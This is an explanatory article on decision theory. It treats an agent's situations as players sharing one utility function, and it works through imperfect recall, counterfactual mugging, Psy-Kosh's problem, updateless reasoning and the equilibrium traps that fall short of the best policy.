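# One agent's situations as players with a shared utility function: why a policy chosen at the start can beat equilibria of local choices

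## What does it mean to treat an agent's situations as players in a game?

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It can also describe a single agent that has to act more than once or may face any of several circumstances. Theorists treat each situation in which the agent may have to choose as a separate player, and give all the players the same goal. How the agent should behave then becomes a question about how a group with a common goal should behave. Theorists do this because such a group can get stuck in a pattern of choices that no member can improve alone, although a joint change would leave all of them better off. An agent that chose its whole plan of action at the start could avoid this, though that depends on some important assumptions.

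### The terms

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a bet on a fair coin with utility 10 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected utility of 5. The usual rule of rational choice, called the MEU Principle in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

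A *situation* is a state of information in which the agent must act. Someone who looks out of the window in the morning is in one situation if they see rain and another if they see sun. A *policy* assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation, such as "take the umbrella if it rains, leave it if it's sunny". The *ex ante expected utility* of a policy is its expected utility as judged before any observation. In this example, let the probability of rain be 0.3, and let the utilities be 8 for having an umbrella in the rain, 0 for getting wet, 6 for carrying an umbrella in the sun and 10 for having no umbrella in the sun. Taking the umbrella only if it rains then has an ex ante expected utility of 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 = 9.4. Never taking it gives 7, always taking it gives 6.6, and taking it only in the sun gives 4.2. These are the only policies without randomization, and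 randomizing among them cannot give more than 9.4, so the first is the *best policy*, meaning the one with the highest ex ante expected utility.

Game theorists draw the possible courses of events as a tree. Each branching point belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is an action, and each end point gives the utilities of the outcome. An *information set* is a group of decision points in the tree that the agent cannot tell apart when it acts. Lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) illustrate this with a simplified poker: a player who holds a queen cannot tell whether her opponent has a king or a jack, so both deals lie in one information set. The same actions must be available at every point in the set, since otherwise she could tell the points apart by her options. Each of an agent's situations corresponds to an information set, which contains every point in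 the tree where the agent would know exactly what it knows in that situation.

An agent has *perfect recall* if it always remembers what it has observed and done. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde et al., 2024) defines this precisely: the agent must have reached any two points in the same information set through the same sequence of its own information sets and actions. The poker player can meet this condition without knowing her opponent's card. A man who cannot remember whether he locked his front door fails it, because the two points he confuses differ in what he did. In the extreme case, called *absentmindedness*, an agent passes through one information set more than once in a single play, as when a driver cannot tell the first exit of a motorway from the second.

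*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example in which two friends want to meet at a party but do not know which party the other will choose. Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0. This is a *common-payoff game*, a game in which each outcome is worth the same to all players. The players are in a *Nash equilibrium* when none of them would gain by switching to a different act while the others' choices stay fixed. Both friends going to A is a Nash equilibrium, because a friend who switched to B alone would get 0 instead of 3.

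### Building the game

To turn one agent into a common-payoff game, begin by listing the situations in which it may have to act, and number them from 1 to n. Appoint a player for each. This player is a *self*: the agent as it is in that one situation. The moves of self i are the actions open to the agent in situation i. Once every self has picked a move, the picks a1, ..., an together settle what the agent does everywhere, so a combination of moves in the game is simply a policy of the agent. What remains is to give the players a payoff, and each of them receives the ex ante expected utility of that policy:

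U(a1, ..., an) = the sum, over all outcomes z, of P(z | a1, ..., an) × u(z)

Here u(z) is the agent's utility for outcome z, and P(z | a1, ..., an) is the probability, judged at the start, that z occurs if the agent follows the policy.

In the umbrella case there are two selves, one for rain and one for sun, and under the best policy both receive 9.4. Only one of them acts on any given morning, yet its payoff includes what would have happened in the other weather. This is because the selves are a modelling device, and the payoff they share is the agent's expected utility before it looks out of the window (its ex ante expected utility). If each self instead updated on the weather it saw, they would no longer share a payoff. A self can even belong to a situation that the policy never leads to. In an ordinary game tree, where nothing responds to what the agent would have done, changing only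 the action in that situation leaves the ex ante expected utility unchanged, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games*. This need not hold when the environment can predict the agent, a case taken up below.

Up to this point the construction assumes nothing about how the agent reasons. Every policy it could follow has its entry in U, good and bad alike. An assumption comes in with the question of which policies are stable. Call it a *local change* when the agent changes its action in one situation while the policy stays fixed in all others. An *equilibrium among selves* is a policy that no local change improves. In symbols, for every situation i and every alternative action b that the agent could take there,

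U(a1, ..., ai, ..., an) ≥ U(a1, ..., b, ..., an).

This is the Nash condition applied to the selves. A best policy meets a stricter condition, because it must do at least as well as every other policy, including those that differ from it in several situations at once. The *gap* is the ex ante expected utility of the best policy minus that of the equilibrium the selves are in.

The weaker test rests on the idea, stated by Tewolde and colleagues, that a player at one information set has no influence over which actions she chooses at the others. This seems a fair description of an agent that deliberates afresh each time and cannot bind itself. It is less obviously right for an agent whose choices in different situations all come from the same reasoning, and much of the dispute over the remedies is about whether it applies to such an agent.

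The terms used in the technical papers can be confusing. Researchers who study imperfect recall call an equilibrium among selves a "multiselves equilibrium". They reserve "Nash equilibrium" for the original, undivided player, who can revise her entire strategy at once, so in a one-player game it means the best policy. Berker and colleagues avoid the confusion by writing "optimal strategy" for the one-player case.

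### How the payoffs can depend on one another

In the umbrella case, U is the sum of two terms. One depends only on the action in the rain and the other only on the action in the sun, so each self can choose its best action without considering what the other does. With four kinds of weather and two actions in each, a function of this form would take eight numbers to describe.

That changes when something in the environment can predict the agent. Suppose a lender can tell whether applicants would repay, and rejects those who would not. A rejected applicant never reaches the day of repayment, but he was refused the loan because of what he would have done on that day. If a predictor foresees which of two actions the agent would take in each of four situations, it can attach any payoff to each combination of actions. There are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and therefore 16 free numbers, compared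 with eight in the weather example. With ten situations there would be 1,024. These figures are the most the mathematics allows, and they don't show that payoffs in real environments vary this freely.

Forgetting has the same effect without any predictor. An agent might act four times in a row, always knowing which turn it is but forgetting its earlier actions. With two actions available each turn, the game tree has 16 end points, which can have any utilities. Tewolde and colleagues show more generally that, for any polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, they can construct a game of imperfect recall whose expected utility is that polynomial. Their result also covers absentmindedness.

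### Monday and Tuesday

The smallest interesting case has two situations with two actions each. An agent acts once on Monday and once on Tuesday, and each time it goes left or right. It always knows which day it is, but on Tuesday it has forgotten what it did on Monday. The utility is 2 if it goes right on both days, 1 if it goes left on both days, and 0 if the two choices differ.

| | Tuesday: right | Tuesday: left |
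|---|---|---|
| **Monday: right** | 2 | 0 |
| **Monday: left** | 0 | 1 |

Each cell holds one number, because the Monday self and the Tuesday self receive the same payoff. Each cell is also a policy of the one agent, so the agent has four policies to choose from if it does not randomize. If it goes right with probability p on Monday and, independently, with probability q on Tuesday, its ex ante expected utility is

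U(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

which for a toss of a fair coin on each day makes 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Tewolde and colleagues use the same game, without the days, as their illustration of an agent that can fail to coordinate with itself.

The tree has one decision point on Monday and two on Tuesday, one after each Monday choice. The agent cannot tell the Tuesday points apart, so they form one information set and share one self. Because they differ in what the agent did on Monday, the agent lacks perfect recall. It is not absentminded, though, since no course of events passes through the same information set twice.

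The set of players depends on what the agent forgets. If the agent remembered Monday's choice, "Tuesday after right" and "Tuesday after left" would be separate situations, so there would be three players instead of two and eight policies instead of four, even though the actions and outcomes would be the same.

### Where the framing comes from

The idea is about as old as game theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* credits with inventing the mathematical theory in 1944, treated bridge as a game for two players, each of them a partnership. Such a player knows North's cards when North bids and must have forgotten them by the time South bids. This reverses the translation by turning several people into one forgetful player. Notes for the University of Amsterdam's *Game Theory 2024* (2024) still explain games without perfect recall as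 if different agents played on the student's behalf in different rounds and could communicate only a little.

In a 1953 paper on games and information, Harold Kuhn introduced an agent for each information set. According to *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021), Kuhn mentioned the agents to "personalize the interpretation" and then defined perfect recall without them. Heymann and colleagues also warn that "agent" has a different meaning in the model Hans Witsenhausen published in 1971 for control theory. There, an agent is a decision maker with a range of possible observations, and so may cover many information sets. A self, as defined above, is an agent in Kuhn's sense.

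In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Reinhard Selten (1975) addressed the problem that an equilibrium can contain unreasonable plans for parts of a game that play never reaches. The ordinary table of a game, in which each player picks a complete strategy, does not expose every fault of this sort. He therefore proposed an "agent normal form", a table in which the separate agents of each player choose. The agents of one player share that player's payoff, so a game with a single original player becomes a common-payoff game. Selten had games with perfect recall in mind, which excludes the forgetful agent of Monday and Tuesday, but the same construction applies to that agent without change.

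Researchers still treat an agent's situations as separate players. *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) splits every agent into "incarnations", one at each of its information sets, on the view that an agent should by definition act only once. Berker and colleagues treat a forgetful player as a team of agents acting on her behalf, partly because engineers can design AI systems to discard information, as makers of poker programs have done.

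Writers on updateless decision theory reached the same picture by asking how an agent should act when others respond to predictions of what it would do in situations that may never arise. They described the agent's versions in different situations as players in one very large game, played once, with a single shared utility function. In UDT 1.0, the first form of the theory, each version looks for the best action in its own situation, while in its successor, UDT 1.1, the agent picks the whole policy. In both, the agent keeps using the probabilities it had at the start, whatever it has since observed, and the players' common payoff depends on this.

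## When do the selves share one utility function?

The construction stipulates that all the selves share one payoff, but people don't usually deliberate that way. They *update*, replacing their starting probabilities with probabilities conditional on what they have observed. Someone who has looked outside and seen rain doesn't consider how their plan would have turned out in the sun. Selves that update count only the branches of the tree that they may still be in, so two selves with the same tastes can rank the agent's policies differently.

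### What updating leaves out

In the umbrella example, a self that sees rain and updates stops counting the utility of the sunny case, but it still picks the right action because nothing it does in the rain could change that utility.

After updating, a self stops counting outcomes in the possibilities it has ruled out. If its action still affects those outcomes, as may happen when a predictor is involved, the action that looks best to the self may not be part of the best policy.

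The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid the $10 after tails. The agent first hears of all this when the coin has already landed tails. If utility is simply money, the two policies look like this from three points of view:

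| Policy | Before the toss | After tails | After heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay if asked** | 45 | −10 | 100 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 45 is 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100. All three columns use the same utility function for money and differ only in the probabilities. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, used $100 and $10,000, which makes paying worth $4,950 before the toss. He also ruled out the easy justifications for paying by stipulating that the deal will never recur and that the agent had no chance to bind itself beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if it refused.

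An agent that refuses to pay forgoes $45 of ex ante value because its tails self no longer uses the payoff that the construction assigned to it. This isn't a failure of coordination, since only the tails self has a decision to make. Judged ex ante, refusing isn't even an equilibrium among the selves, because the tails self could raise the value from $0 to $45 by paying.

### Ten people and a coin

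The same conflict can arise without a predictor. Psy-Kosh, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, devised a problem that needs only ordinary people and a coin, and *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* gives its usual form. Ten people who care about the same charity sit in separate rooms. The organizer tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider", and on tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person whether they are a decider, but nothing about the others. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the organizer donates as follows:

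- $1,000 if the coin landed tails and all nine deciders say "yea";
- $100 if it landed heads and the only decider says "yea";
- $700 if every decider says "nay", whichever way the coin landed;
- nothing if the deciders disagree.

The ten people can stand for ten selves of one agent, since they share a goal and each chooses only what to say if they turn out to be a decider. Before the toss, the policy where everyone says "yea" has an expected value of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550, and the policy where everyone says "nay" has an expected value of 700. No other combination of answers, randomized or not, does better than 700.

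Now one of them learns that she is a decider. Nine people in ten are told this after tails and one in ten after heads, so her probability for tails rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If all the deciders say "yea", she now expects a donation of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = 910, while "nay" is still worth 700. Every decider can make the same calculation, but if they all act on it, the donation averages 550.

Her probability and arithmetic are correct. If the ten people played many times and always said "yea", the donation would average 910 over the rounds in which she was a decider. But 910 is the wrong figure for choosing a policy, because it leaves out the half of all rounds in which she is not a decider. In those rounds the probability of tails is 0.1, so a policy of "yea" is worth only 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 190. Averaging the two halves gives 0.5 × 910 + 0.5 × 190 = 550, the figure that everyone accepted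 before the toss.

The comparison of 910 with 700 has another fault. It changes everybody's answer at once, while a decider who acts alone changes only her own. These are the expected donations when the other nine people all have the same answer ready:

| Her answer | The others' answer | Judged ex ante | Judged by her as a decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **yea** | yea | 550 | 910 |
| **nay** | yea | 130 | 70 |
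| **yea** | nay | 355 | 10 |
| **nay** | nay | 700 | 700 |

The 130, for instance, is the average donation if she alone would say "nay". After heads, she is the decider one time in ten, so the donation averages 0.1 × 700 + 0.9 × 100 = 160. After tails, the deciders agree only if she isn't among them, so the donation averages 0.1 × 1,000 = 100. The average of 160 and 100 is 130.

Judged ex ante, all-yea and all-nay are both equilibria, because one person switching alone lowers the group's expected payoff from 550 to 130 in the first case and from 700 to 355 in the second. All-yea is worth 150 less than all-nay. The last column has the same two equilibria, so updating doesn't change which patterns are stable, but it makes the worse one look better to the people who have to answer. A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, which treats the problem as a game with a single utility function,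 points out that nobody should say "nay" alone if the others have settled on "yea".

If the ten people reason so much alike that one person's answer determines everyone's, then she does choose between all-yea and all-nay. But her reasoning then also determines what the deciders say when she isn't one of them, so those rounds belong in her sum, which again comes to 550.

One commenter on *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* proposes that each decider take credit only for her share of the donation. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = 110 to her, and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = 140. These are a fifth of 550 and 700, the expected donations before updating. Updating made tails nine times as likely as heads, and dividing the credit among nine people cancels that factor. The proposal therefore gives the right answer, "nay", by undoing the update. It's hard to see an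 independent reason for dividing the credit, since the charity gets the whole $1,000 however many people agreed to it.

*SUDT*, which sets out a simplified updateless decision theory, has a more extreme version with a million people and a coin that lands heads only once in 1,000 tosses. On heads, Omega asks everyone to choose H or T, and on tails it asks one person at random. The group succeeds if everyone chooses H after heads, or if the one person chooses T after tails. Agreeing on T therefore works 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for agreeing on H. Yet anyone Omega asks should now think heads about 1,000 times as likely as tails, and so will expect agreement on H to be almost certain to work. *SUDT* calls this a "probably counterfactual mugging". The benefit of T lies in cases that the person now considers very unlikely, whereas in the original mugging the benefit of paying lies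 in a branch that the agent has ruled out.

### Tastes that change, and tastes about oneself

So far the selves have differed only in their probabilities, but they can also disagree about what is good. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1955) studied people who give less weight to enjoyment the further off it is. He showed that such a person will generally abandon today's best plan the next day, unless the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each further day of delay.

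Suppose a person can have 60 units of enjoyment tomorrow or 100 the day after. They weight enjoyment by 1 if it is immediate, 1/2 if it is a day away and 1/3 if it is two days away. Today the earlier option is worth 60 × 1/2 = 30 and the later one 100 × 1/3 = 33.3, so they plan to wait. Tomorrow the earlier option will be worth 60 and the later one 100 × 1/2 = 50, so they will take the 60. If the weight instead halved with each day of delay, the earlier option would be worth 30 and the later one 25 today, and 60 and 50 tomorrow, so they would prefer the earlier option both times.

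This person has learned nothing between the two days, so keeping the starting probabilities wouldn't help. Modeling the two days as a common-payoff game requires choosing whose weights to use, and today's self and tomorrow's self would choose differently. Strotz considered two responses. The person can bind their later self, or consider only plans that the later self will carry out.

Selfishness causes a similar problem. A selfish person and their exact copy would each describe their goal as "that I do well", but they want different things because "I" refers to a different person in each case. A commenter on *SUDT* concludes that updateless decision theory is incompatible with selfishness of this kind. The theory does allow a utility function that favours the first copy over the second, but both copies must then favour the first. Selves share one utility function only if it ranks outcomes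 without using words such as "me" and "now", which refer to different things for different selves.

### Why judge by the starting probabilities?

Both sides in the dispute over updating accept all the figures above. They disagree about what the tails self has reason to do.

One argument for paying is that someone who builds an agent before the toss, and will keep whatever it earns, maximises expected utility by building one that pays. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask more generally what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical time. They credit this perspective to Gauthier (1989) and Meacham (2010). But the argument comes close to assuming what it should prove to the tails self. The best policy has the highest ex ante expected utility by definition, and the tails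 self wants to know why that still matters after the toss.

Another argument concerns stability. An agent that updates, but expects to meet Omega one day, can see that it would do better on average by being the kind of agent that pays. If it can change itself, it will become that kind of agent. An agent that already judges policies by its starting probabilities has no such reason to change. This matters for AI systems that can rewrite their own decision procedures, because work on a procedure is wasted if the system will predictably replace it.

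The stability argument gives an updating agent a reason to prepare for a toss beforehand, but not a reason to pay in a mugging it never prepared for, as in Nesov's problem. Cooper and colleagues raise a related difficulty using Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box and leave a second box containing $1,000. Causal decision theory, which judges acts by what they cause, favours taking both boxes, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box. An agent that follows this theory may still want to commit to taking only the closed box if it can do so early enough to influence the prediction. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment the agent makes during its life is early enough. What the agent "would have committed to" therefore depends on which earlier time is meant and on how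 the agent evaluates commitments at that time. Cooper and colleagues settle this for their own purposes with an evidential standard, which treats the agent's policy as evidence about what the predictor has done.

Some defenders of updateless reasoning make a weaker claim. Armstrong (2011) proposes a decision theory for problems that involve copies or near-copies of an agent. He makes the practical claim that agents who follow the theory can secure certain gains, and says he isn't making a normative claim that it is ideal. Someone who thinks it is irrational to pay Omega can agree with the practical claim.

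### Why should the tails self care?

Nesov himself states the objection to paying. The coin has landed, nothing good will come of handing over the money, and the agent will never see the reward. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* tries to weaken the objection with an everyday case. Your friend Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize, and picks the losing one. Several readers thought you would owe him the $100, but another pointed out that you have a continuing friendship with Bob and not with Omega. It's also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from a friend who wouldn't have repaid him, which the case needs to count as a counterfactual mugging.

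A commenter on *SUDT* develops the objection more carefully. He supposes that the decider cares only about outcomes in worlds he inhabits. Such a decider refuses Omega, even by updateless standards. The author replies that a decision theory takes an agent's values as given, so refusal is correct for anyone who has these values. He concedes that this lets a critic describe updating as a kind of value, by assigning the same utility to every outcome that the deciding self doesn't experience. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent with that utility function does what an updating agent does.

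He gives two reasons for resisting the redescription. First, when he imagines existing only as a possible computation that can still influence the real world, he finds that he would still care about the real world. Second, in some cases the agent's choice determines whether it exists. Suppose one policy guarantees that the agent will exist with utility 20, while another gives it an even chance of existing with utility 30 or not existing. If the constant is c, the second policy is worth 15 + c/2. The first policy is better if c is 0 and the second if c is 20, and nothing about updating determines which number to use. The second reason seems stronger, since a critic may not share the feeling that the first appeals to. But it counts more against this way of expressing the objection than against the tails self's indifference.

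The starting probabilities are another difficulty. Another commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines No-mega, who rewards people for being the kind who would refuse Omega. Let No-mega's reward be $100, and let p be the probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. A policy of paying is worth 45 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 100 × p, so paying is better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. Defenders answer that once you have met Omega, No-mega is far less likely. However, an updateless agent cannot use that encounter to choose its policy. It must have considered Omega more likely than No-mega from the start, and if it was wrong, it will keep acting on the mistake.

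A self that updates might also have a reason to pay if it can't be sure that it is the real agent. Cooper and colleagues explore this idea for problems with predictors. In the mugging, suppose that after heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent as if the coin had landed tails. An agent that hears the request can't tell whether it is the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. If it thinks these equally likely, and would want the real agent to have the $100 even if it is itself the simulation, paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45, the same as before the toss. The agent pays because it still doesn't know how the coin landed. This reason to pay disappears if Omega can predict the agent without creating anything that the agent could mistake for itself.

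### A fixed rule about acts

Paying Omega seems to require an odd attitude to possible worlds. Perhaps the agent thinks the heads world is as real as its own. Or perhaps it thinks only its own world is real, but still cares about the heads world in proportion to that world's starting probability.

One can also read an updateless agent as following a fixed rule about acts, without attributing either view to it. The rule rates each act using the starting probabilities, and the agent does whatever the rule rates highest. The agent may still update its beliefs and be certain that the coin landed tails. The 0.5 in the calculation was once somebody's degree of belief, but it is now just a number in the rule. Such an agent resembles a person who keeps a promise because keeping promises is right, without expecting to profit. Similarly, a decider in Psy-Kosh's problem can believe that the coin probably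 landed tails and still say "nay".

This reading answers the complaint that the agent must be confused about which world it is in, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt the rule. A builder has the reason given above, that the rule earns more on average by the builder's own probabilities. After tails, the agent has no reason to follow the rule other than the rule itself. It doesn't matter for the game among selves which reading is correct, because the selves have a common payoff as long as they all rate their acts by the same fixed function. The remaining question is whether they can find the policy that maximizes that payoff.

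## Why can selves with the same goal settle on less than the best policy?

Selves with the same goal can fail to find the best policy even if they know all the relevant facts and calculate correctly. Each self controls the action in only one situation. If reaching the best policy requires changes in two situations, and either change alone would make things worse, no self has a reason to change first.

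### Two tests for a policy

The definitions of an equilibrium and a best policy differ only in the alternatives that the policy has to match or beat:

| | Equilibrium among selves | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Changes it must survive** | Any change in one situation | Any change in any number of situations at once |
| **Alternatives to check, with ten situations and two actions in each** | 10 | 1,023 |

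Every best policy is an equilibrium, because changing its action in one situation produces another policy, and no policy has a higher ex ante expected utility than a best one.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, credit this point to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1972) and call it obvious. Marschak and Radner worked on team theory, which studies groups whose members share a goal but may have different information. The selves are such a group, since each knows only what the agent knows in its own situation. Team theorists call a strategy "person-by-person optimal" if no member can improve it alone. De Waal and van Schuppen (2000), in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces*, trace the idea to a 1962 article by Radner, which began as a discussion paper, Radner and Marschak's *Team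 Decision Problems* (1955).

If the agent has finitely many situations and actions, a best policy exists, and so at least one equilibrium has no gap. The selves may still settle on an equilibrium with a positive gap, which is called a *trap*.

### Every equilibrium of the Monday and Tuesday game

In the Monday and Tuesday game, the agent gets 2 for going right on both days, 1 for going left on both days and 0 if the days differ. For example, suppose someone hides a spare key on Monday, forgets where, and has time to look in only one place on Tuesday. The shed (right) is safer than the doormat (left), but someone who searches the shed won't find a key under the doormat.

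The two selves can get stuck going left on both days, even though they may both know that going right twice is worth 2. If the Monday self expects the Tuesday self to go left, going right would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. The Tuesday self is in the same position, because it can't see what happened on Monday and must rely on its belief about Monday's choice.

With p and q again as the probabilities of going right on Monday and on Tuesday, the earlier formula multiplies out to

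U(p, q) = 3pq − p − q + 1.

The Monday self takes q, the chance that the Tuesday self goes right, as fixed. Going right is worth 2q, because it pays 2 if the Tuesday self also goes right, and going left is worth 1 − q. Right is therefore better if q is above 1/3, left is better if q is below 1/3, and the two are equally good if q is exactly 1/3. The same holds for the Tuesday self, with p in place of q.

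This is enough to find every equilibrium. If q is above 1/3, the Monday self must go right for certain, and then so must the Tuesday self. If q is below 1/3, both must go left. If q is exactly 1/3, the Monday self is willing to do anything, but the Tuesday self is willing to randomize only if p is also 1/3. That leaves three equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Ex ante expected utility | Gap |
|---|---|---|
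| **Right on both days** | 2 | 0 |
| **Left on both days** | 1 | 1 |
| **Right with probability 1/3 on each day, independently** | 2/3 | 4/3 |

The randomizing equilibrium is the worst of the three because the two choices differ 4/9 of the time. It's easier to see why neither self can improve it if the formula is written another way:

U(p, q) = 2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3).

If only one self changes its probability, the other self's bracket stays at zero, so the value stays at 2/3. If both selves raise their probability of going right by 0.1, or both lower it by 0.1, the value rises by 0.03. If one raises its probability by 0.1 and the other lowers its own by 0.1, the value falls by 0.03.

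The payoffs determine the threshold of 1/3, but not what each self should believe about the other. An agent that has gone left every Tuesday for years has good evidence that q is low, so the Monday self goes left. The Tuesday self has similar evidence about Mondays and goes left too. Each has an accurate expectation and responds to it correctly, and the agent keeps getting 1. Many people will feel that the selves should simply see that right is better for both. The equilibrium condition alone doesn't justify that step, but theories of team reasoning, discussed below, try to.

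### How large the gap can be

Tewolde and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit by replacing the payoff of 2 with an arbitrarily large number. If going right on both days pays L, the formula becomes

U(p, q) = Lpq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Going left on both days is still an equilibrium, because a self that goes right alone still gets 0. This equilibrium is still worth 1, so the gap is L − 1. Going right is now worth Lq and going left is worth 1 − q, so a self should go right if q is above 1/(L + 1).

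| Payoff for right on both days (L) | Gap when both go left | Probability of right above which a self should go right |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 33.3% |
| **9** | 8 | 10% |
| **99** | 98 | 1% |
| **999** | 998 | 0.1% |

In this version of the game, the more the selves lose by staying in the trap, the more easily small errors can break it, because each self needs to be more confident that the other will go left. Suppose L is 99 and the Tuesday self intends to go left, but goes right by accident 2% of the time. Going right on Monday is then worth 0.02 × 99 = 1.98 and going left is worth 0.98, so the Monday self should go right. That gives the Tuesday self a reason to go right deliberately.

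That changes if the agent is heavily penalized when its choices on the two days differ. Let L be 99 again, but let mismatched choices have a utility of −100 instead of 0. Going right on Monday then has an expected utility of 99q − 100(1 − q) and going left has (1 − q) − 100q, so right is better only if q is above 101/300, or about 34%. Going right on both days is still better than going left on both by 98, but an occasional accidental right turn is no longer enough to make the agent switch from left to right.

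Utility also has no natural unit, so a gap of 998 means little until we know the scale. In the version without a penalty, we can rescale the utilities so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0. Going left on both days is then worth 1/L, and the gap is 1 − 1/L. As L grows, the agent loses nearly the whole difference between the best and worst outcomes. The game was built to produce this loss, so we can't infer from it how often agents face anything similar.

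### More than two selves

Suppose that an agent acts in n situations instead of two, and gets 2 if it goes right in all of them, 1 if it goes left in all of them and 0 otherwise. Consider a self that thinks each of the others will go right with probability q, independently of one another. All n − 1 of them go right with probability q^(n−1), and all go left with probability (1 − q)^(n−1). The self should therefore go right if

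2q^(n−1) > (1 − q)^(n−1), which means q > 1 / (1 + 2^(1/(n−1))).

The required probability is 1/3 with two selves, 41.4% with three, 48.1% with ten and 49.8% with a hundred, and it approaches 1/2 as the number grows. With many selves, the ratio of q to 1 − q is multiplied by itself many times, so even a small difference between the two can outweigh the fact that "all right" pays twice as much. Raising the payoff for "all right" also helps much less when there are many selves. If it pays 1,000, the required probability is 0.1% with two selves, but 31.7% with ten and 48.3% with a hundred.

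These figures assume that the others choose independently. If a self is sure that the others will all do the same thing, it needs only a 1/3 chance that they will all go right, however many there are. At that threshold, going right is worth 2 × 1/3 and going left is worth 1 × 2/3, just as with two selves. A self's beliefs about how the others' choices are connected can therefore matter as much as how likely it thinks any one of them is to go right.

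Having more selves also makes it harder to leave "all left" through a joint change. Ten selves who don't randomize have 1,023 other policies. One is worth 2 and the rest are worth 0. If nine selves switched together and the tenth didn't, the result would be worse than "all left".

### Strict traps and traps of indifference

A Nash equilibrium is *strict* if each player's strategy is the only best response to what the others do. In a *strict trap*, any change by a single player makes things worse. "Left on both days" is an example, and so is agreement on "yea" in Psy-Kosh's problem.

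In a *trap of indifference*, at least one self could change its action without gaining or losing anything. Suppose the agent gets 2 for going right on both days and nothing in every other case, so that U = 2pq. Going left on both days is an equilibrium worth 0. If only the Monday self switches to right, the payoff stays at 0.

This trap is much weaker than the strict one. Going right is never worse than going left, and it's better if there is any chance that the other self will go right, whereas the strict trap required a chance above 1/3. If the Monday self switches for no reason, it loses nothing, and the Tuesday self can then gain 2 by following. In the strict trap, the self that switched first would lose 1 for as long as the other failed to follow.

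With more selves, indifference becomes a more serious obstacle. If there are ten and only "all right" is worth more than 0, then every policy in which at least two selves go left is an equilibrium worth 0. These make up 1,013 of the 1,024 deterministic policies. The selves can move among them without losing utility, and if nine happen to be going right, the tenth will gain by joining them. But until then no self has a reason to prefer right, and one that has switched to right may just as well switch back.

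The ten-self game that also pays 1 for "all left" contains both kinds of trap. "All left" is a strict equilibrium. The 1,002 policies in which at least two selves go left and at least two go right are also equilibria, worth 0, because no single switch can make all ten match.

Randomization can cause indifference too. Emmons and colleagues describe two self-driving taxis, each of which can take one group of people home or another group to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same one. If each taxi tosses a fair coin to choose its trip, the expected payoff is 1.5. Neither can improve on this alone, because whatever one taxi does, the other makes the same trip half the time. Two policies are best, and both have a payoff of 2. Even if both taxis aim at a best policy, they may aim at different ones and end up making the same trip.

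Sometimes a self is indifferent because the policy never leads to its situation. Tewolde and colleagues also draw the three-player version of the Monday and Tuesday game, in which the agent remembers Monday's choice. Going left in all three situations is worth 1, and no local change improves it. If the Monday self went right, the Tuesday self would go left, for a payoff of 0. The self for "Tuesday after right" never acts, so changing its choice leaves the payoff at 1. In the version without memory, by contrast, every local change lowers the payoff. If the Monday self in the game with memory went right by mistake once in a thousand times, the self for "Tuesday after right" would raise the ex ante value by 0.001 × 2 = 0.002 by going right.

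In an extreme case, no part of a decision can be changed alone. *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2020) gives an example in which each component of a decision is chosen by a different agent and the components must add up to 1. Changing only one component would break this rule, so every permitted policy passes the one-at-a-time test, however bad it is. This can't happen in the game among selves defined above, because the actions available in one situation don't depend on the choices in the others. But the example shows that which bad policies an agent can get stuck on depends partly on how the theorist divides up its decision.

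### Searching one situation at a time

Each policy in the Monday and Tuesday game is a point on a square, with p increasing from west to east and q from south to north. The height of the ground at each point is U. The height is 1 at the south-west corner ("both left"), 2 at the north-east corner ("both right"), and 0 at the other two corners. In a local change, either the Monday self moves the point due east or west, or the Tuesday self moves it due north or south.

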